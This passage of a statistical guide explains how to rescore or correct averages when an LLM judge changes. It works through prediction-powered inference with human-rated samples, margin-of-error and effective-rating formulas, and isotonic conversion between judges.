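Scoring every old text with the new judge is the most expensive of these remedies, but it requires no formula or assumption about how the judges differ. Sunkavalli's calls cost about 0.4 cents each, or $460 in all. At that rate, rescoring 100 summaries from each of 20 systems would cost about $8, though long source articles would raise the price. A company with ten million stored scores would pay around $42,000, and rescoring only some of the texts starts to make sense.

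A team selecting the best texts can rescore some of them and convert the old scores of the rest to the new judge's scale. Zhang and Yang simulated this for Qwen's update. The top 30% by old scores contained 78% of the proposals that a full rescoring would have selected. Mixing new scores with scores converted by an isotonic curve raised this to 83%. A statistical model that combined old and new scores reached 90% to 94% with 80 to 150 calls to the new judge.

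However, a selection that matches the new judge's more closely isn't necessarily better. The isotonic selection fell 0.32 points short of the best possible one on the reviewers' soundness ratings, while the statistical model's fell 0.46 points short.

### Correcting an average with human ratings

With a small set of human ratings, a team can correct a system's average under any judge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the method for machine-learning predictions in general, though its formula for averages was already known in survey statistics. People rate a random sample of the texts, and the judge scores both the sample and the unrated texts:

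corrected average = judge's average on unrated texts − (judge's average on sample − human average on sample)

Suppose a judge gives an average score of 4.2 to 1,000 summaries that no human has rated. On a random sample of 100 other summaries from the same system, the judge averages 4.3 and human raters average 3.8. The judge therefore scores 0.5 too high on average, and the corrected average for the 1,000 summaries is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7. This is slightly below the human average because the sample happened to contain better summaries, going by the judge's two averages.

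If an updated judge is exactly one point harsher, its averages are 3.2 and 3.3, and the corrected average is again 3.2 − (3.3 − 3.8) = 3.7. The correction still works if a judge gives every summary a 4, because the result is 4 − (4 − 3.8) = 3.8, which is the human average. Corrected averages from different judges are comparable because they all estimate the average rating that people would give, as long as the human raters apply the same standard.

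The judge's quality affects only the precision of the result. The 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of judge − human / rated texts + variance of judge's scores / unrated texts)

If the differences between the judge's scores and the human ratings have a variance of 0.36, and the judge's scores have a variance of 0.64, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.36/100 + 0.64/1,000) = 0.13. If the human ratings have a variance of 1, using them alone would give a margin of 0.20. In *Revisiting inference after prediction*, Motwani and Witten (2023) confirmed that the method's intervals are valid however bad the predictions are. An earlier correction method they tested is valid only under conditions that rarely hold.

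Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human ratings the judge saves:

effective ratings = human ratings / (1 − r² × (1 − human ratings / all texts))

Here r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. In the example, r is 0.8, so 100 human ratings are worth 100 / (1 − 0.64 × (1 − 100/1,100)) = 239. With a correlation of 0.514, G-Eval's average on SummEval, the same 100 ratings would be worth about 132. Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and advises using the human ratings alone if r² is below 0.2. GPT-4's relevance scores for Pegasus, which barely correlated with the experts' scores, would not have reduced the number of human ratings needed.

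Inconsistent human raters also limit the savings. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used a similar correction with the automatic metrics of the time. On news summaries and question answering, it cut costs by only 7% to 13%. They derived this formula:

saving factor = (1 + noise) / (1 − r² + noise)

Noise is the variance between raters divided by the variance in the texts' true quality, and r is now the correlation with noise-free human scores. The noise was 1.00 for the overall quality of news summaries, so even a perfect metric (r = 1) would have a saving factor of (1 + 1) / (1 − 1 + 1) = 2. The team would still need half as many human ratings as it would without the metric.

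The correction works only if the team randomly selects the texts that people rate. If people rate only summaries that look suspicious, the correction measures the judge's error on only those summaries. The team also shouldn't use the rated texts to adjust the scoring prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is on the rest. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per system and sets 15 as the minimum.

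The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with biased judges, significance tests on uncorrected rating-scale scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error has high agreement, but with less noise to hide it, the judge's bias is more easily mistaken for a real difference between systems.

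It is risky to apply a correction fitted on one system's answers to another system's. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this with answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used one system's answers to fit an isotonic curve that converts a cheap judge's scores into those of GPT-5, which stood in for human raters. The curve also worked for three other systems, but it overestimated the scores of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on average. They recommend checking a small sample from every new system or period. If the average error isn't close to zero, they recommend refitting the curve or not reporting absolute scores for that system.

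### When the old judge no longer exists

If the team has kept the summaries and their source articles, it doesn't need access to the old judge. The new judge can rescore every summary, which makes the old scores unnecessary. If there are too many summaries to rescore in full, the formula for correcting averages also works, with the new judge's scores replacing the human ratings and the stored old scores replacing the judge's scores.

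Suppose the old judge gave 20,000 stored summaries an average score of 3.90, and the new judge scores a random 200 of them. The old judge's average for those 200 was 3.95 and the new judge's is 3.45, so the new judge's estimated average for the whole collection is 3.90 − (3.95 − 3.45) = 3.40. If the differences between the two judges' scores for each summary have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 0.11. This method works even if the judges rank the summaries differently. It estimates the average the new judge would give, which may differ from the average people would give.

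If the team has lost the summaries but kept their scores, it can convert the average only by fitting a formula to other texts that both judges have scored, such as an old anchor set. It can't check whether the lost summaries would have shifted by the same amount as the anchors. There is a real risk that they wouldn't have, since Zhang and Yang's anchors overstated Gemma's shift and understated GPT-5.5's.

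If some of January's summaries still exist, human ratings can make the old scores usable even after the judge that produced them is gone. People can rate a random sample of those summaries, and the team can combine the ratings with the stored scores to put January's average on the human scale. The team can correct June's average in the same way with the new judge's scores, so the two judges never have to score the same text.
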